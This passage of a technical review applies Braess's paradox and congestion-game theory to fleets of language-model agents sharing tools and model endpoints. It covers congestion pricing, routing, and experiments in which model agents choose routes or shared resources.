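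The improvement leaves everyone worse off, which meets the strict criterion, even though the agents choose from a list of two endpoints. The earlier proof that this cannot happen with lists assumed that an unchanged endpoint slows down only when it gains load, but here the second endpoint slows down because it loses load. Transport researchers call this the Downs–Thomson paradox, in which a wider road draws passengers away from public transport, which then runs less often. *The Downs-Thomson paradox*, by Afimeimounga, Solomon and Ziedins, models the road as a single-server queue and public transport as a service that carries people in batches. A model endpoint that waits to fill a batch before starting work would resemble the public transport in that model.

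### Rate limits and retries

A rate limit caps how many requests a tool accepts in a given time. The tool rejects the rest with an error, and the agent usually waits and tries again. Requests below the limit face no added delay. If N agents call at once and the tool accepts R requests a second, the last request gets through after about N/R seconds, so the delay for a large burst grows in proportion to the number of agents.

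Retries make these delays worse. If a share p of all attempts fails and agents keep trying, each success takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average. If half of the attempts fail, the tool receives twice as many requests as the agents need. When rejected attempts count towards the limit, or a server spends time on calls that later time out, less capacity is left for useful work. The delay then rises with load, as the theorems require, but faster than in an ordinary queue.

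Agents may also switch to another provider after an error. Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, studied routers that choose among providers of the same kind of tool. Existing routers such as Portkey and LiteLLM try providers in order of priority. When one fails, they fall back on another and stop using the failed one for a while. In 270 live calls to three search providers, Chu and colleagues found different patterns of delay even though every call succeeded. Measurements of how delay grows as agents' retries accumulate seem to be lacking.

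The closest theoretical result concerns systems that permanently reject some requests. *A Paradox in a Queueing Network with State-Dependent Routing and Loss* (Ziedins, 2007) analyses parallel routes, each with two queues in series and limited waiting room. Each arrival chooses the route that minimises its own expected loss from being rejected. Faster service at the second queue can change these choices so that the total expected loss rises. Separate parallel routes are series-parallel, so they would be immune to Braess's paradox if each arrival were minimising a sum of steady delays. That immunity does not carry over to tools that drop requests.

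### Routing by live queue lengths

The equilibrium calculations assume that agents respond to average delays. If a router can see current queue lengths instead, it can avoid a crowded route when a faster one is open, but this may not prevent the paradox.

*Braess's paradox in a queueing network with state-dependent routing* (Calvert, Solomon and Ziedins, 1997) studies two parallel routes, each with two queues in a row. Arriving customers know the queue lengths and choose the route with the shortest expected time. For some service rates, expected transit time increased when customers could also cross from one route to the other after the first queue, again based on the queues ahead of them. Customers know how long the queues ahead of them are, but they still have no reason to consider the delay they cause to those who arrive later.

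Live information can also make traffic unstable. *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox* (Bittihn and Schadschneider, 2020) simulates cars that move from cell to cell along a road and cannot overtake. In its test network, the slowest route in use takes about 764 time steps at equilibrium without the extra road and between 895 and 978 with it, depending on which equilibrium the traffic reaches.

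In earlier simulations of four cases, the two researchers found that drivers who relied on their own past travel times reached the predicted equilibrium every time. Drivers who used live traffic counts reached it only in light traffic, and in dense traffic they swung back and forth around it. In one dense case, live information produced the paradox although the equilibrium calculation had predicted a gain. Agents that all read the same queue length before any of their requests arrive could cause similar swings.

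### When delay changes demand

The analysis so far assumes that the number of agents stays the same after a new tool is added. In practice, users may submit fewer tasks when the service is slow. *Braess's Paradox Implies Reduced Demand* (Levinson, 2026) adds this response to Braess's original network. In its main example, adding the cross link raises the cost of a journey from 70.14 to 80.00, and the number of journeys falls from 3.66 to 3.33.

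The converter workflow behaves the same way. Suppose users run eighteen agents when each takes 300 seconds, and one fewer for every 10 seconds of added delay. With the converter, the workflow settles at sixteen agents that take 320 seconds each. The delay has risen by 20 seconds instead of 60, but two tasks no longer run, so measuring only delay would miss part of the harm.

Elastic demand can shrink the increase in delay but cannot turn it into a decrease. The delay could return to 300 seconds or less only if users ran fewer agents than before, but at that delay they would start the missing agents again. The converter therefore still does harm when N is in the range from 14 to 42, as long as N is the number of agents before the change.

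Levinson also varied the strength of the response and the highest cost travellers would accept. The link raised the cost and reduced demand in 97 of the 143 combinations. In the other 46, the cost did not rise and demand grew. These counts depend on the values he chose, so they do not estimate how common the paradox is.

### Model serving as a congestion game

Two recent papers apply congestion games to model services. In *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, Guo, Bai and Jin (2025) ask what price a provider should charge when users can divide their requests among competing providers. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and the others respond. Here the provider sets a price, and the users then settle into an equilibrium.

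Each user has a fixed number of tokens to process and minimises a total cost. For user i, the cost of a token at provider j is

w_p p_j + w_q Q_j + w_d d_ij − b_j.

Here p_j is the price, d_ij the transmission delay and b_j the value users attach to the provider's quality or brand. The weights w set how much each factor matters. The congestion term Q_j is the total number of tokens sent to the provider divided by its capacity, so congestion grows linearly with load and has no saturation point. Guo and colleagues proved that the users have exactly one equilibrium for any set of prices.

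They then fitted the model to traffic on OpenRouter, which routes requests to many model providers, and reached an R² of about 0.90. Their pricing method earned over 95% of the best possible profit with less than 5% of the computing time of an exhaustive search. The fit suggests that a linear cost function can describe how users divide their traffic, at least for daily totals, but it does not measure delay directly.

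The providers in this model form a simple list, but the list argument does not rule out the paradox here. That argument applies at fixed prices to many small users who all weigh price against delay in the same way. Guo and colleagues model larger users, such as whole applications, which also consider the congestion that their own requests cause one another. Their analysis treats the set of providers as fixed.

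*Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Bergemann, 2026) comes closer to the question of an added option. It models users who share one pool of computing capacity and want to adapt a language model to their own tasks. They can either put examples in the prompt (in-context learning) or retrain the model on their data (fine-tuning), which takes more computation. Each user has a negligible effect on total load and chooses a method and an amount of data, weighing accuracy against computation and congestion.

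Zhang and colleagues proved that the level of congestion at equilibrium is unique. Surprisingly, a base model that covers a wider range of tasks can increase congestion when computation is cheap. Making fine-tuning more expensive can also increase congestion at first, before users move to the lighter method. Users are not necessarily worse off, since they may get more accurate models in return. The increase in congestion corresponds at most to the weak form of the paradox.

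They also compared a platform that offers only in-context learning with one that offers both methods. Adding fine-tuning never lowers the platform's maximum profit, although it may increase the computing load. In their survey of 21 large AI platforms, the share offering both methods rose from 9.5% in 2021 to 71.4% in 2025. The comparison adds an option and lets users respond, but it measures the platform's profit, not the users' costs. A platform could earn more from a new option while its users wait longer, so the result does not rule out the paradox.

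## What the agents minimise, and for whom

The converter slows the eighteen agents down because each agent minimises its own time. If a planner instead minimised their total time, a new tool could not increase that total, because the planner could leave the tool unused. This holds for any option set, including those that fail the matroid test, and even when endpoints get faster under load.

The guarantee covers only the total. If the planner lets two agents use the converter, the average falls slightly, but the other sixteen agents each finish 10 seconds later than before. A company that owns all eighteen tasks may not mind. If the tasks belong to eighteen customers, each would gain only if the planner let them take turns with the converter. A planner that minimised the slowest agent's time would leave the converter unused, because any use of it makes some agent take more than 300 seconds.

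### One company's fleet

A company that owns all the agents wants to minimise their total time, as the planner does, but it can do so only if some part of the system acts to reduce that total. If the developer tells each agent to finish its own task as fast as possible, each agent compares only its own times and picks the converter. All eighteen then take 360 seconds, even though one company owns them all.

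The instruction looks sensible because the company wants every task finished quickly. It also works well in a test with one agent, which takes 220 seconds on an old route and 20 seconds with the converter.

Even without a bridge option, a fleet of agents with the same instructions can waste capacity. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave sixteen language-model agents one job each and told each only to complete its own. In one test, server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. When agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round, all sixteen first chose A. The ten that A rejected all moved to B, and the eight still left all went back to A. This happened in all twelve groups. Groups that could not see the counts finished their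 jobs sooner.

In another test, server A had just recovered from a failure, and the agents had nine jobs and one round left. Seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. When agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 knew that A could recover and had seen a record of a successful request to it, all nine chose A in each of 24 trials. A completed six jobs and B was idle. All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused in this way.

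This loss differs from Braess's paradox because the agents were not at an equilibrium. With eight others at A, an agent had a 6 in 9 chance of success there but would have been certain to succeed at B. Seven agents at A and two at B is the only split from which no agent gains by moving, so the agents would have reached the efficient result if they had pursued their own interests better. They had the same information and mostly made the same choice. Ezaki and colleagues gave the members of some groups different numbers, without saying what the numbers were for. With two of the models, these groups spread their requests better and completed more jobs than groups whose members all had the same number. A fleet therefore needs both a suitable goal and a way to make its agents choose differently from one another.

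### A few large operators

Shared tools often serve several companies, each with a router that directs many jobs. Each company considers the delay its jobs cause one another but ignores the delay they cause other companies' jobs. The table shows what happens in the converter workflow if the eighteen agents are divided equally among companies and each company minimises its own agents' total time.

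| Companies | Agents in each | Agents using the converter | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 to 4 | 298 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 311 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 360 |
| 18 | 1 | 18 | 360 |

With two companies, each sends five agents over the converter and two along each old route, so fourteen agents use each shared tool. If a company moved one more agent from a private step to a shared tool, that agent would wait 150 seconds there and delay the company's seven other users by 10 seconds each. That adds up to 220 seconds, more than the 210 the private step takes. Moving an agent the other way would save the company 200 seconds at the tool but add 210 at the private step. So neither company changes its routes, and each company's agents take 11 seconds longer on average than before the converter was added.

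In this workflow, fewer and larger operators reduce the loss, but Kameda analyses a case in which only large operators incur a loss. Two identical servers each have their own operator and stream of requests. Each server can complete μ requests a second and receives φ, so a request takes 1/(μ − φ) seconds on average. A new connection then lets each operator forward requests to the other server, adding t seconds to each forwarded request. Each operator chooses its forwarding rate x to minimise the mean time of requests that arrive at its own server.

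Forwarding looks pointless, because the other server is no faster and the transfer takes time. But an operator that forwards a little traffic speeds up the φ − x requests it keeps at home. It also slows down the x requests it has already sent away, and it ignores the effect on the other operator's requests. Near the even load, each extra request per second changes a server's delay by 1/(μ − φ)² seconds. Forwarding more therefore pays as long as

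(φ − 2x)/(μ − φ)² > t.

Both operators stop at x = [φ − t(μ − φ)²]/2. Each server then sends away as many requests as it receives from the other, so both queues are as long as before, but a share x/φ of all requests now takes t seconds longer.

For example, suppose each server can complete 10 requests a second and receives 8, so the mean time is 0.5 seconds. With a transfer time of 1 second, each of the first requests an operator forwards takes 1 second longer but saves the operator's other requests 2 seconds in total. Each operator ends up forwarding a quarter of its requests, and the mean time rises to 0.75 seconds for both. With a transfer time of 2 seconds or more, neither operator would forward anything, so cutting the transfer time from 2 seconds to 1 makes both operators' requests take 50% longer on average.

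Kameda proved that the loss occurs exactly when t is above zero and below φ/(μ − φ)². It is largest halfway between these limits, where the mean time is 1 + φ/[8(μ − φ)] times the original. This ratio grows without limit as the load approaches capacity. But the added delay is always less than t/2, because each operator forwards less than half of its requests. At a load of 9.9 requests a second, the worst case multiplies the mean time by about 13, but only if a transfer takes 495 seconds. If it takes 0.1 seconds, the loss is less than 0.05 seconds. Kameda also noted in 2013 that no severe loss of this kind seemed to have been found, although many independent providers already shared the internet.

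In this model, the loss disappears if one operator runs both servers or if every request chooses for itself. When each request chooses for itself, a single small request gains nothing from a transfer to an equally slow server. By the same calculation, if two equal operators shared each server in the example with a 1-second transfer, neither would forward any requests, because each would have only half as many to protect from delay.

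The result limits the earlier finding that choosing one endpoint from a list is immune to the paradox. In Kameda's model, each request also uses one of two servers, one of which takes longer to reach. Milchtaich's result for lists rules out a loss for everyone among small independent agents, even when the time to reach an endpoint differs between agents. It does not cover operators that each steer a large stream of requests. Kameda cites a condition, found by Korilis and colleagues, under which operators of the same kind are safe when their traffic has a common start and destination. The two-server model has no common start and resembles companies that each run their own model server and can send overflow to one another.

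### Congestion prices

An operator can let its agents choose for themselves and still reach the planner's result if it changes what they minimise. Suppose that n agents use a resource with delay c(n), so that their total delay is n × c(n). A small increase in load raises this total at the rate

c(n) + n × c′(n),

where c′(n) is the slope of the cost function. The term c(n) is the delay that the added load itself meets. The other term, load times slope, is the delay it causes everyone else, and is known as the *congestion price*.

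Agents that add this price to their own delay when they compare routes switch only if doing so lowers total delay. They settle where no small shift of traffic would reduce it further. That point is the planner's optimum as long as the total delay on each resource rises at least as steeply at high load as at low load. Pigou's tax on the busier road works the same way.

In the converter workflow, a shared tool with n users takes 10n seconds and its slope is 10, so its congestion price is also 10n seconds. A private step always takes 210 seconds and has no congestion price. Agents therefore count a shared tool as 20n seconds and prefer it to a private step until it has about 10.5 users, which gives 21 uses across the two shared tools. Each of the eighteen agents uses one shared tool, or two if it uses the converter, so about three agents use the converter. The average time is about 298 seconds.

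At that point, the time and prices on every route add up to 420 seconds. An agent with the converter waits 105 seconds at each of the two shared tools and adds 105 for each price. An agent on an old route waits 105 seconds at its shared tool, adds 105 for the price, and spends 210 on its private step. The agents need the price only to compare routes. If a tool provider charged them an equivalent amount of money and kept it, each agent's time and payment together would be worth 420 seconds, which is worse than the 360 seconds without any price. An equal refund to every agent, whichever route it takes, would bring that total back to about 298 seconds.

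For the standard queue, the congestion price is load/(capacity − load)², and it rises much faster than the delay.

| Requests a second, with capacity for 10 | Delay in seconds | Congestion price in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

In the earlier example of two queues and a new link, 16 requests arrived every second, and the link raised the time each took from 2.5 seconds to 3. With congestion prices, the route over the link would appear to take 6 seconds at the original loads and the old routes 4.5. No request would use the link, so each would still take 2.5 seconds.

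To set the price, a router needs the slope of delay against load at the current load, which an average of past delays does not show. If an endpoint gets faster under load because of its cache, the slope is negative and the price becomes a discount. Total delay may then have several local minima, and agents that follow the price could settle at one that is not the lowest.

### Routing agents with other goals

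Researchers tried this kind of remedy on Braess's paradox long before language-model agents existed. Tumer and Wolpert (1999), in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, placed a learning agent at each router of a simulated data network. Instead of the cost to its own packets, each agent minimised the total cost of all traffic minus the cost that would remain without its own traffic. If a shared tool in the converter workflow has n users, this difference is

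10n² − 10(n − 1)² = 10n + 10(n − 1).

The agent minimises its own delay plus 10 seconds for each of the other users, which is the congestion price calculated for whole agents. Tumer and Wolpert's simulations used a cruder version that left out all traffic to the same destination.

Wolpert and Tumer introduced the problem with Braess's own calculation, in which the cost rises from 83 to 92. The table below gives simulated costs per packet on the same network, taken from the later journal version of their paper, *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2002).

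| Load | Self-interested, without link | Self-interested, with link | New goal, without link | New goal, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

The link helps both kinds of agent in light traffic, but at a load of 4 it raises the cost by 21% for self-interested agents and by less than 2% for those with the new goal. The self-interested agents knew the recent load on every router, while the others had to estimate the effect of a choice from similar past cases.

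The new goal did not remove the paradox everywhere. In a larger network under the heaviest traffic, the added links still raised the cost from 187.4 to 191.6, compared with a rise from 186.7 to 205.1 for self-interested agents. The simulation also replaced some of the learning agents' estimates with exact calculations based on every router's load. Without those calculations, the learning agents did worse than self-interested agents in the larger network, so a goal that matches the total cost is of little use unless agents can learn which choices lower it.

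Wolpert and Tumer also showed that minimising the total delay of current traffic can raise the average delay over time, because packets sent now slow down later ones. A dispatcher for agents has the same problem when it optimises only the current batch of jobs.

*D3C* (2022), by Gemp, McKee and colleagues, lets agents find a suitable goal themselves. In its example, four drivers each need 65 minutes without an extra road. With the road, drivers that learn by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting their choices to shorten their own journeys, settle at 80 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.23. Each D3C agent starts out minimising almost only its own loss. If that loss rises, the agent changes how it shares losses with the others, and if it falls, the agent keeps the current mix. Over 1,000 runs, D3C drivers came close to the optimum on average. They also had shorter journeys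 than drivers that minimised only their own journey times on 1,000 random networks that exhibit the paradox.

D3C does not need a central authority to set prices, but the agents have to exchange their losses and be willing to take on part of one another's. In the traffic experiments, they could also calculate exactly how a change of route would affect every agent's loss. Companies that share a public endpoint would rarely have that information about one another.

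### Congestion-aware routing among models

A company that runs its own model servers has the information and control it needs to use congestion prices. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (Guo, Jasin and Lin, 2026) works out how such a company should route jobs that need one of two labels, such as "safe" or "unsafe" for a user's prompt. The router sends a job to one model and, depending on the answer, either assigns a label or queries another model. It minimises the combined cost of wrong labels, query fees and time in the system.

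Each model is a queue whose price is the congestion price given above multiplied by the cost of a second's delay. Guo and colleagues proved that a routing policy is optimal exactly when each type of job uses only its lowest-priced plans, at the prices produced by the resulting traffic. Plans can therefore be chosen separately for each type of job, as long as the prices reflect the load from all types.

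They compared this policy with a router that counts each model's fee and processing time but ignores queues. With two types of job, the congestion-aware policy lowered the total cost, which includes wrong labels, fees and delay, by 5.80% on average and by up to 24.42%. These costs were calculated for invented job types and servers. In a separate example, the policy lowered the cost by 14.96%, even though the busiest server under the other router was in use only 64% of the time. With identical models, the two policies often performed equally well.

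The comparison shows why common ownership is not enough. Both routers act for the whole company, but one ignores the waiting that its choices cause. Guo and colleagues found that including processing time while ignoring queues did not always lower the actual cost. A router can send so much traffic to a slightly faster model that the extra waiting exceeds the processing time saved.

They did not test the effect of adding a model. Under the full objective, an added model cannot raise the lowest achievable cost, because the router can leave it idle. Guo and colleagues derived a test for when it should do so. A model should get no jobs of a given type if its fee plus the cost of its processing time is at least

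(penalty for a wrong label) × (accuracy on one label + accuracy on the other − 1)/2.

If a wrong label costs $2 and a model is right 70% of the time on both labels, the limit is $0.40 a query. The test assumes that the models err independently given the true label. A router that ignores queues has no such protection, because a new model could lower the cost the router calculates while raising the actual cost.

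According to Guo and colleagues' survey of routing methods, well-known systems such as RouteLLM and FrugalGPT do not include response time in their objective. Two systems from 2026, RouterWise and Cascadia, account for how routing changes the load on each model. Guo and colleagues' own method does not cover external endpoints whose delays depend heavily on other customers' traffic. A company using such an endpoint can estimate the congestion price and apply it to its own requests, but it cannot make other customers do the same.

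### Agents that serve different people

When agents act for different users, there may be nobody who can set a common goal. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood) distinguishes problems of control, in which an agent does not act as its own user would prefer, from problems of cooperation, in which agents work badly together. If each agent in the converter workflow belongs to a different user, the loss is purely a problem of cooperation, because each agent does what its user asked.

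Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, measured how much groups lose when each user has a separate agent. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings:

- researchers share a limited overnight budget of tokens;
- programmers need their code changes tested and merged before a deadline;
- urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic;
- a group of people place a joint food order or booking.

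In each setting, a single coordinator serving all the users was compared with a team in which each user had an agent and the agents could exchange messages. The table gives the results for two Claude models in the first three settings. The budget and code-change results are percentages of the best possible value. The clinic results are the percentage of successful cases in scenarios where information about a patient arrived over several calls.

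| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code changes | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.6 | 70.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |

For the joint orders and bookings, the outcome depended on whether the group honoured one user's explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team. With the token budget, teams that could not exchange messages did far worse, reaching only 7% and 2% of the best value. At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, silent teams did as well as or better than talking teams for four of the five models.

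These experiments changed only the number of agents managing the resources, not the resources themselves, so they do not test Braess's paradox. Much of the loss also has a different cause than in a congestion game, where self-interested agents overuse a shared resource. With the token budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. In the joint orders, agents often committed the group before reading a message containing the request. A congestion price would not correct either failure.

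A different remedy worked in each setting. With the token budget, adding an agent to direct the others improved results at every team size. For the code changes, teams reached 97% of the best value once all agents knew the release manager's priorities and a lead agent had dropped the least important change. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book a same-day visit instead of offering an alternative, to act on information from other callers, and to finish the booking before ending the call. With a separate agent still acting for each patient, these instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

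## Whether learning agents settle into the worse outcome

Real agents may stop switching before they reach the equilibrium, but the harm in the converter workflow begins before that point. The average time exceeds the original 300 seconds once more than six of the eighteen agents use the converter, and every agent is slower than before once more than twelve do. The harm therefore depends on how many agents start using the converter and keep using it after its advantage has gone.

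### People in the laboratory

More than twelve people tend to take the bridge route. In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) had groups of 18 people play a game for money with the same delays as the converter workflow. Each group played 40 rounds with the bridge and 40 without it. On average, 14.82 players took the bridge route. At that number, the bridge route takes about 328 seconds and an old route about 374, both longer than the 300 seconds without the bridge.

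The average covers all 40 rounds. Choices moved slowly towards the equilibrium, in which all eighteen players take the bridge, but the number of players on each route kept varying from round to round. Players who first played 40 rounds without the bridge chose much the same routes as those who started with it, so they gave up a better outcome they had already experienced. In the version of the game that Goodyear and colleagues later used, a player receives 400 points a round minus the travel cost, and adding the bridge lowers the equilibrium payoff from 100 points to 40. Rapoport and colleagues concluded that players with experience converge to the equilibrium routes despite a sharp fall in earnings.

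The equilibrium is fairly easy to find in this game because the bridge is the best route whatever the other players do. Gisches and Rapoport tested a network that has no such route. It starts with four routes, and two added links create two more. Adding the links raises every player's equilibrium cost from 190 to 240, with six players on one new route and twelve on the other. A player who takes the busier new route replaces a fixed cost of 130 with a link cost of 10 per user, which is worse for the player if more than thirteen players use that link. The 180 participants, in ten groups of 18, played 60 rounds on each network. The number of players on each route still converged to the equilibrium over the rounds.

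Gisches and Rapoport also list earlier experiments. One found strong support for the paradox in groups of 10, 20 and 40 players, and several others found a weaker but statistically significant effect.

### Language models in the same game

Goodyear and colleagues gave the eighteen-player game to agents running GPT-4o, in a version that OpenAI released in August 2024. The agents played 40 rounds with the bridge and, in separate runs, 40 without it. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each prompt had to contain the rules, the costs and a record of the earlier rounds. Goodyear and colleagues varied that record in three ways, which gave eight formats:

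- a full transcript of the earlier messages and the agent's replies, or a short summary of each round;
- the agent's payoff in each round, or its regret;
- the routes that everyone chose, or only the agent's own.

*Regret* is the difference between the best payoff an agent could have had, given what the others did, and the payoff it received. Suppose all the other agents take the bridge. An agent on an old route needs 390 seconds when the bridge would have taken 360, so its regret is 30 seconds. An agent on the bridge has zero regret in every round, however slow, because no other route would have been faster.

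The first agent to take the bridge earns 210 points, but when all eighteen take it, each earns only 40. A record of payoffs can therefore make the bridge seem to get worse as the game goes on, even though it remains each agent's best choice.

The table shows the mean number of agents on the bridge, out of eighteen.

| Record of earlier rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff, everyone's choices | 4.74 | 10.88 |
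| Payoff, own choices only | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret, everyone's choices | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret, own choices only | 17.52 | 17.71 |

More agents took the bridge in every case when the prompt gave summaries instead of transcripts, regret instead of payoffs, or the agent's own choices instead of everyone's. With transcripts, payoffs and everyone's choices, fewer than five agents took the bridge on average, too few to raise the average time if that number holds steady. In four of the formats, the mean was above twelve, and with that many on the bridge every agent takes longer than the 300 seconds an even split would take without it. The model, the costs and the agents' goal were the same throughout, so the format of the prompt determined whether the paradox appeared.

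The agents closest to equilibrium were also worse off, because the group slowed down as each agent got better at finding its own fastest route. With 17.71 agents on the bridge, the average time is about 358 seconds. With 4.74, it would be about 298 seconds if that number stayed constant. The true figure for that format must be higher, because agents swung between routes, which raises the average. Even so, Goodyear and colleagues report that payoffs in the bridge game were generally lower with summaries than with transcripts.

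The formats also affected the game without the bridge, where an even split is best. The less busy route had about 15% of the agents on average across the transcript formats, compared with about 40% across the summary formats. Under the game's travel-time formulas, a steady 15% to 85% split gives an average trip of about 344 seconds, compared with about 304 for a steady 40% to 60% split. Swings around these splits would raise both averages.

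The bridge's apparent effect depends on these baselines. Nearly all agents with transcripts of their own regret took the bridge, which puts their average at about 356 seconds. They were probably already taking 344 seconds or more without it, so the bridge may have added little or no delay. For agents with summaries of regret, the time rose from roughly 304 seconds to at least 355. A developer could reach different conclusions about the same tool after changing only how the agents record their past delays.

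The agents' written reasoning may partly explain the differences. Agents with full transcripts often considered only the last round. Agents that could see everyone's choices tried to predict what the others would do and sometimes drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one expected other drivers to move to a route and then moved there too. Goodyear and colleagues treat these observations as anecdotal.

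GPT-4o is now an old model, and Goodyear and colleagues called for tests with newer models that reason at length before answering. Nobody seems to have repeated the Braess game with models from 2026.

### Newer models and the problem of choosing differently

The closest experiment with a recent model uses two roads and no bridge. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents chose between two identical roads each day. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026. A road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on it, so everyone needs 60 minutes if the agents split evenly. Every agent saw its own choices and travel times from the previous five days. Some groups also received a daily message.

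| Daily message | Average minutes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Almost all agents change road every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 | Smaller swings |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | Close to an even split |
| The same tip, with a warning that others may follow it | 95 | About 96% stay on one road |

The warning kept agents on the crowded road, apparently because each expected the others to move to the empty one. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes and could have cut this to 26.4 minutes by being the only one to switch. Few switched, even after 100 days. Agents running Claude Haiku and Gemini also followed the tip less often when it came with the warning, but they did not get stuck on one road.

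Twelve groups of 20 people stayed close to an even split, whether they received the travel times or the tip with the warning. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people averaged 44.

Language-model agents can also reach an equilibrium on two roads. Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, simulated 40 commuters who chose between a route that takes 20 minutes plus 3 per user and one that takes 40 minutes plus 1 per user. On the first day, all 40 took the first route, which is faster when empty, and each needed 140 minutes. Within six days they settled with 15 on the first route and 25 on the second, where both take 65 minutes.

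These agents also learned from their own past trips, but unlike the uninformed agents in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment, they did not all switch at once. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues prompted the agents to be reluctant to change. In a related simulation of departure times, agents without this reluctance settled more slowly or not at all. If only some agents react to a slow day, the group is less likely to overshoot.

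In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents share a single limited resource. In each round, each agent decided independently whether to request one unit. An agent gained a point for requesting a unit when total demand was within capacity, or for holding back when demand exceeded capacity. Otherwise it lost a point.

When four agents competed for two units of a resource, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku in 53.8%. Agents that each decided by coin toss would overload it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson suggest that the models drew similar conclusions from the same short history and therefore acted together.

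The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak evidence because the runs also differed in the personalities the prompts gave the agents and in how much randomness the experimenters added. Mori and Johnson warn that these differences may account for part of the gap. Personality alone could matter a great deal, since overload in runs with three agents and one unit ranged from 25% when the prompts described every agent as cautious to 89% when they described every agent as optimistic.

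Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models in a group whose members took part in an overload in about 21% of rounds on average. But an overload of two units needs at least three of the four agents, so at an overload rate of 72.5%, the average agent would have taken part in an overload in more than half of the rounds.

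Even if larger models do cause more overload, this is evidence about coordination, not Braess's paradox, because there is only one resource and nobody adds an option or makes one faster. The overload rate also doesn't measure how far the agents are from equilibrium. If three agents request the two units, each loses a point. If one of them had held back, demand would have been within capacity, but that agent would still have lost a point, so none gains by changing its choice alone.

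The experiments with roads and limited resources show that similar agents find it hard to choose differently from one another. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, a 2025 paper, also notes that language-model agents that rely on prompts alone still have difficulty reaching stable outcomes, especially when the equilibrium requires random choices. In the eighteen-agent converter workflow, however, the agents don't need to choose differently, because the converter is the fastest route for each of them whatever the others do. Agents that reason alike and correctly will therefore all choose it, and their similarity speeds up the move to the worse outcome.

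With thirty agents, the best choice does depend on what the others do. At equilibrium, twelve agents use the converter and everyone needs 420 seconds, compared with 360 without it. If all thirty reasoned alike and took the converter, each would need 600 seconds. That would not be an equilibrium, since any agent could save time by leaving. But if they all left together and later all returned, the group could keep falling back into this slower state. An equilibrium calculation can therefore underestimate the loss as well as overestimate it.

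### Programs that learn by trial and error

*Dilemmas in Computational Societies* (1995) applied the paradox to software agents long before language models, showing that adding resources to a computer system can lower overall performance. It demonstrated this with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies and varies the solutions that score best, and a computational ecosystem, in which many programs compete for shared resources. According to the paper, distributed algorithms in this case are "provably unable to achieve globally optimal performance".

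That claim is too broad if it covers programs that share a goal. *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* (Tao, Baxter and Weaver, 2025) describes separate routers that learned the best traffic pattern on Braess's network. It appeared online in 2025, but its references end in 2001 and the work seems to date from about then.

Six packets entered the network at each step. One router chose which of the two original routes a packet would start on, and another chose whether to send packets over the added path. Each router chose at random, with probabilities it adjusted as it learned. Whenever packets arrived, every router received the same reward, which was lower the longer those packets had taken. Each router then raised the probability of the choices that tended to come before high rewards, which is the policy-gradient method named in the paper's title.

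In a typical run, the router at the entrance sent half the packets each way, and the other router stopped using the added path. Each packet's travel time was then 83, the lowest possible average, compared with 92 at the selfish equilibrium. The routers did not know the network's layout and exchanged only the reward. Their shared goal let them avoid the paradox, as Wolpert and Tumer's agents mostly did.

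In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) simulated 200 commuter agents that learned only from their own delays. Half started from each of two points on a version of Braess's network, and all had the same destination. The agents used Q-learning. Each kept an estimate of the delay on every route and updated it after each trip. It usually took the route with the lowest estimate but sometimes tried another at random, less often as the simulation went on.

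Michailidis and colleagues report that the new link raises the total delay at equilibrium from 300 to 400, while the lowest possible total stays at 300. After 10,000 steps, agents that all learned at the same rate had settled at a total between 300 and 400. The exact figures are uncertain because the delay formulas printed in the paper give an equilibrium total of 400 even without the link. If the result is right, self-interested learners can avoid some of the added delay even if nobody changes their goals.

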